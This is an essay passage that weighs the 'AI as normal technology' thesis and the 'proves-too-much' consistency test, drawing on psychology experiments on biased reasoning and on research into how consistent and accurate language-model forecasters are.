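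We should be equally careful with the claim that AI is the *first* technology to do something. The telegraph was the first practical way to send detailed messages across a continent in minutes, and the aeroplane was the first heavier-than-air machine to carry people on powered, controlled flights. If being first in some important respect made a technology incomparable, we could have learned nothing about any major invention from earlier ones. oliviahelens compares the spread of AI to that of smartphones and social media, which are not agents either. But oliviahelens concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about slow adoption, and brings up agency mainly to argue other points.

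Narayanan and Kapoor deny that they are arguing from continuity in this way. They write in their guide, "We aren't classifying technologies as 'normal' and 'abnormal'". They describe their thesis as a causal account in which AI affects the world when people deploy it, not when a laboratory builds it, and many of the limits on deployment lie outside the system. An AI that redesigned itself would still have to wait for a drug trial to finish or a law to change. They also don't try to say what comes after the world they describe. They compare this to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when someone could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

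This is a good answer about adoption because it gives a reason, which critics can test, why AI adoption should resemble electricity's. The AI Futures Project thinks the reason fails for AI companies, which are lightly regulated, know the technology better than anyone, and can immediately use a new model in their own research. The answer is less useful on control, because knowing that AI has its effects through deployment doesn't establish whether a deployed agent will stay within the limits people set.

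People who hold a causal account can also revise it in response to evidence that a general faith in continuity would lead them to ignore. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* reports Narayanan as saying that he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Such an assistant would do many jobs without anyone first building a separate product for each, and his argument relies partly on the time it takes to build those products.

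## Whether consistency checks change judgement, and whether they improve it

Narayanan reportedly named in advance something that would change his assessment of AI. The proves-too-much test gives people a reason to reconsider by showing that two of their own judgements conflict, even though nothing new has happened. Psychologists have studied how people respond in similar situations, using questions about the death penalty, logic puzzles and moral dilemmas. Computer scientists have since looked at whether more consistent forecasts are also more accurate.

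### Judging evidence as if it pointed the other way

In 1979 the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper gave 48 Stanford students two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Half the students firmly supported the death penalty and half firmly opposed it. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure online with 118 people. In both experiments, participants rated how well each study was conducted, from −8 to 8.

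| | Supporters' rating | Opponents' rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1979: study finding that it deters | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| 1979: study finding that it doesn't | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Repeat: study finding that it deters | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| Repeat: study finding that it doesn't | 0.8 | 2.3 |

Each side preferred the study that agreed with it. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested two ways of correcting this. They told some participants to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or juror, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same if its results had favoured the other side. According to Stafford (2017), in *How to overcome bias*, those told to be objective were just as biased as the students in 1979, while those who considered the opposite showed no bias. Considering the opposite also worked better in a second experiment,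 on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. But the two experiments had only 150 participants in total, so a small bias may have gone undetected.

This instruction resembles the proves-too-much test in making people apply the same standard to welcome and unwelcome cases. It also suggests that telling an objector to be even-handed will achieve little, and that a critic should instead name a particular case to compare.

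However, fairer ratings may not change beliefs much. The 1979 experiment became famous because both sides said the mixed evidence had made their views more extreme, but Guess and Coppock point out that it had no control group. When they randomly varied which evidence people saw, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence, even though they rated unwelcome studies harshly, so people can apparently learn from a study they consider poor.

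It can also be reasonable to rate a study lower because of its result. If a thermometer in Helsinki reads 40°C in January, we are right to suspect the thermometer. Critics have argued that research on political bias in general measures rational updating rather than bias. Ditto et al. (2019) reply that, for their review, they chose the studies least open to this explanation. The same objection could apply to arguments about AI, since someone with good independent evidence for a conclusion has some reason to examine a contrary precedent more closely.

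Related prompts have a mixed record. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that a suggested number influenced experts' estimates less if the experts first listed reasons why it was wrong, although later experiments have contradicted the theory behind the study. In another well-known study, people became less extreme about a policy when they had to explain how it works. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports three attempts to replicate this finding, with 306, 405 and 343 people, in which none of the key effects was statistically significant. So a brief prompt that worked in one experiment might not work in another.

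### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

People who raise a disanalogy objection have usually found it convincing themselves. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) tested whether people are as easily convinced by their own argument when they think it is someone else's. They asked 237 people to answer five logic problems and give a reason for each answer. The participants then saw each problem again, with an answer and reason supposedly from another participant, and could change their minds. For one problem, the researchers secretly presented the participant's own answer and reason as the other person's, and told the participant that he or she had given a different answer.

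About half the participants later said they had noticed. Of those who hadn't, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of the arguments for wrong answers but only 41% of those for right ones, so they weren't just being contrary. In a second experiment with 174 people, the rates were similar, at 58% overall, 69% for wrong answers and 43% for right ones. These participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer and then wrote a justification. Writing the justification rarely changed their answer, and when writing it they were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one.

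In the first experiment, the share of correct answers among people who missed the swap rose from 41% to 62%, but most of that rise comes from the design. The researchers had credited everyone who was wrong with the right answer, and everyone who was right with a wrong one, so 59% would have been correct if they had all kept the answer they were told was theirs. People also rejected bad arguments more often than good ones, which is better evidence of good judgement.

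Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a magazine report on the experiments, adds that people who noticed the swap tended to have done well on the problems. The results therefore describe the weaker or less attentive half of the sample, and careful reasoners may already be more critical of their own arguments.

A critic could use this finding when running the proves-too-much test. Suppose someone says that nuclear inspections are irrelevant because AI is software. The critic could describe a stranger who says that aviation rules are irrelevant because AI is software, and ask whether the stranger has a good point, rather than accuse the objector of inconsistency. The objector's trust in the critic may not matter much. Mercier and Sperber (2019) report an experiment in which people read equally strong arguments from highly trusted or highly distrusted sources, and the source did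 not seem to affect their ratings. However, Mercier and Sperber expect people to put less effort into understanding someone they don't respect.

### One counterexample against a general rule

Once an objector has written out the general rule, the test supplies a case that contradicts it. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) studied whether one such case is enough to weaken a general belief. It used the principle that in life-or-death situations one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Most people agree with this principle, but most also think a surgeon should not kill one person and use the organs to save five patients, even though the principle seems to require it.

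In the first experiment, 195 people judged a series of stories and then rated their agreement with several statements, including the principle. For about half of them, the last story was the one about the surgeon. The analysis covered only the 67 people who came back about six hours later. Among them, those whose last story was about the surgeon agreed with the principle less than the others did, even though nobody had told them about the conflict. The difference was 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 after the delay.

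Horne and colleagues repeated the experiment with 373 people, of whom 117 remained in the final sample. If one person were picked at random from each group, there would be about an 82% chance that the one who hadn't read about the surgeon agreed with the principle more, where 50% would mean no difference. For participants who rated the principle only after the delay, the figure was 67%. So at least part of the change seems to have happened even when nobody was asked about the principle straight away.

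This is encouraging for the test, but probably few of the participants had ever defended that principle in public. Horne and colleagues suggest that people with strong convictions might instead deny that the case bears on their belief, especially if they have already stated it publicly. Someone might say, for instance, that surgeons have special duties to their patients. That would itself be a disanalogy objection, which people who argue about AI are used to making.

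The effect was smaller on a live political issue. In *What information shapes and shifts people's attitudes about capital punishment?*, Miske, Schweitzer and Horne (2019) gave 405 people one of two sets of arguments against the death penalty. One set used statistics and expert opinion on questions such as whether the death penalty deters murder. The other was meant to show that people's reasons for supporting it conflicted with their other beliefs. For example, the reply to the claim that executions save money was that we don't generally let cost decide whether someone lives or dies, which is very close to a charge of proving too much.

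Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale before and after reading. The arguments from inconsistency lowered support by 0.25 points, and the statistics lowered it by 0.68. Miske and colleagues had no group that read nothing, so some of each change could have come from answering the same questions twice. The comparison between the arguments and the statistics is more reliable because the researchers assigned participants at random. It suggests that, where direct evidence about AI exists, an objector will often learn more from it than from being shown a contradiction.

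### Whether consistent forecasts are more accurate

Nobody can look up the right answer to a moral dilemma, so Horne and colleagues could not tell whether people's beliefs had become more accurate. Forecasts can be checked for accuracy, because the predicted event eventually happens or doesn't. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

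*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models give consistent answers to related questions asked separately. The simplest check uses an event and its opposite, whose probabilities should add up to 100%. If a model gives 60% to each, someone could sell a ticket on each outcome for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out only $1, because exactly one ticket wins.

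Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee in this way, but they use a market in which prices move as people trade. If the model gives probability a to the event and b to its opposite, the guaranteed profit in dollars is

V = −2 ln( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

When a and b add up to 1, V is zero. When both are 0.6, the trader's best strategy is to move both prices to 0.5. The trader then gains ln(0.5/0.4), about 22 cents, on the statement that turns out false and loses ln(0.6/0.5), about 18 cents, on the one that turns out true. That leaves a profit of about 4 cents either way. Paleka and colleagues counted a model as failing if the trader could make 1 cent or more, which is the profit available when the model answers 50% and 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed this check on more than half the pairs.

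Another of their ten checks uses conditional probabilities. If a model gives a law a 50% chance of passing, and a company a 40% chance of obeying it if it passes, the model should give a 20% chance that the law passes and the company obeys it. The table shows the correlation between inconsistency and poor accuracy across their forecasters, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
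|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors in a general exam, for comparison | 0.55 | 0.38 |

More consistent models were generally more accurate, but a model's exam results predicted its accuracy nearly as well as the combined checks did. Consistency and accuracy are probably related partly because more capable models do better at both. On the news questions, models that did better on the simplest check tended to forecast slightly worse.

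When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, its accuracy did not reliably improve. A forecaster who always answers 50% passes several of the checks while knowing nothing about the world. Similarly, a person who dismisses every precedent passes the proves-too-much test.

Simple checks also become less informative once nearly every model passes them. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it covers did very well on two checks that compare the probabilities a model gives to different outcomes of one event. But models still contradict themselves when people ask related questions separately. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found that when a version of GPT-5.1 with web search forecast an event and its opposite, the two probabilities typically added up to about 20 percentage points more or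 less than 100%.

Removing a contradiction is easier than improving a forecast. For example, a model might give a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1 point and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5. These forecasts can't both be right, because anyone who wins by 5 also wins by 1. Changing both to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true chances were 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they were 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the change makes it wrong, although the second improves by more than the first gets worse, measured by squared error.

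Yuan and colleagues then trained a small language model to read the reasoning behind each conflicting forecast and revise the forecasts together. They compared it with other methods on 1,587 questions.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Revise using the reasoning, after training | 9.3% better | Reduced by more than 80% |
| Average ten separate forecasts | 6.6% better | Reduced by roughly half |
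| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | 2.8% better | Removed |
| Have an untrained model reconcile them | 4.0% worse | Removed |

The two methods that removed every contradiction improved accuracy less than the two that left some. When Yuan and colleagues trained their model without the reasoning, the improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. If people are similar, an objector who fails the test will gain little from just giving two precedents the same weight, and more from reconsidering why they believed each one was informative.

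### An experiment on disanalogy objections

Nobody in these experiments was judging a precedent for AI, and people may reason differently about that than about surgeons or elections. A direct experiment would measure how much weight people give to a difference before and after they see that it also applies to their own precedent. It could go as follows:

1. Participants consider a question such as whether outside inspectors could make AI companies keep to agreed limits. They rate how much they can learn from each of several precedents, and say which they rely on most.
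2. They read an objection to a rival precedent and rate how much it weakens that precedent.
3. The researchers divide them at random into four groups. One group sees that the difference also applies to their own precedent, and another sees that it applies to a precedent they don't rely on. A third is told to be fair, and a fourth reads something unrelated.
4. Everyone rates the objection and all the precedents again, explains any change, and repeats the ratings a week later.

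The second group is needed because people might lower their rating just from noticing that the objection is very broad. If the first group's ratings changed no more than the second's, the conflict with their own precedent would have had no additional effect.

Each participant should also see both a bare difference, such as "AI is software", and a causal one, such as the difficulty of tracking copies. Pointing out that aircraft aren't software either should weaken only the first. If participants lowered their ratings of both equally, the test would be swaying them without helping them tell good objections from bad ones, and a critic could use it to discredit good objections.

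The researchers would have to record the ratings of both precedents, because some people might come to trust the rival precedent more while others come to trust their own less. These changes could cancel out in an average of the ratings.

The study would need roughly 16/0.25², or about 250, people in each of its four groups to detect an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation four times out of five, which makes 1,000 in all. If two-thirds failed to return for the last step, as happened to Horne and colleagues within a day, it would have to start with about 3,000.

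Researchers would still need to find out whether the participants' judgements had become more accurate. Some questions about AI will have answers within a year, so participants could forecast those before and after step 3. For quicker results, researchers could use an obscure technology from the past and hide its name. Participants would use the histories of better-known inventions to predict how fast it spread, hear objections to some of those comparisons, and revise their predictions. The researchers would already know the answer, so they could compute the Brier scores the same day.
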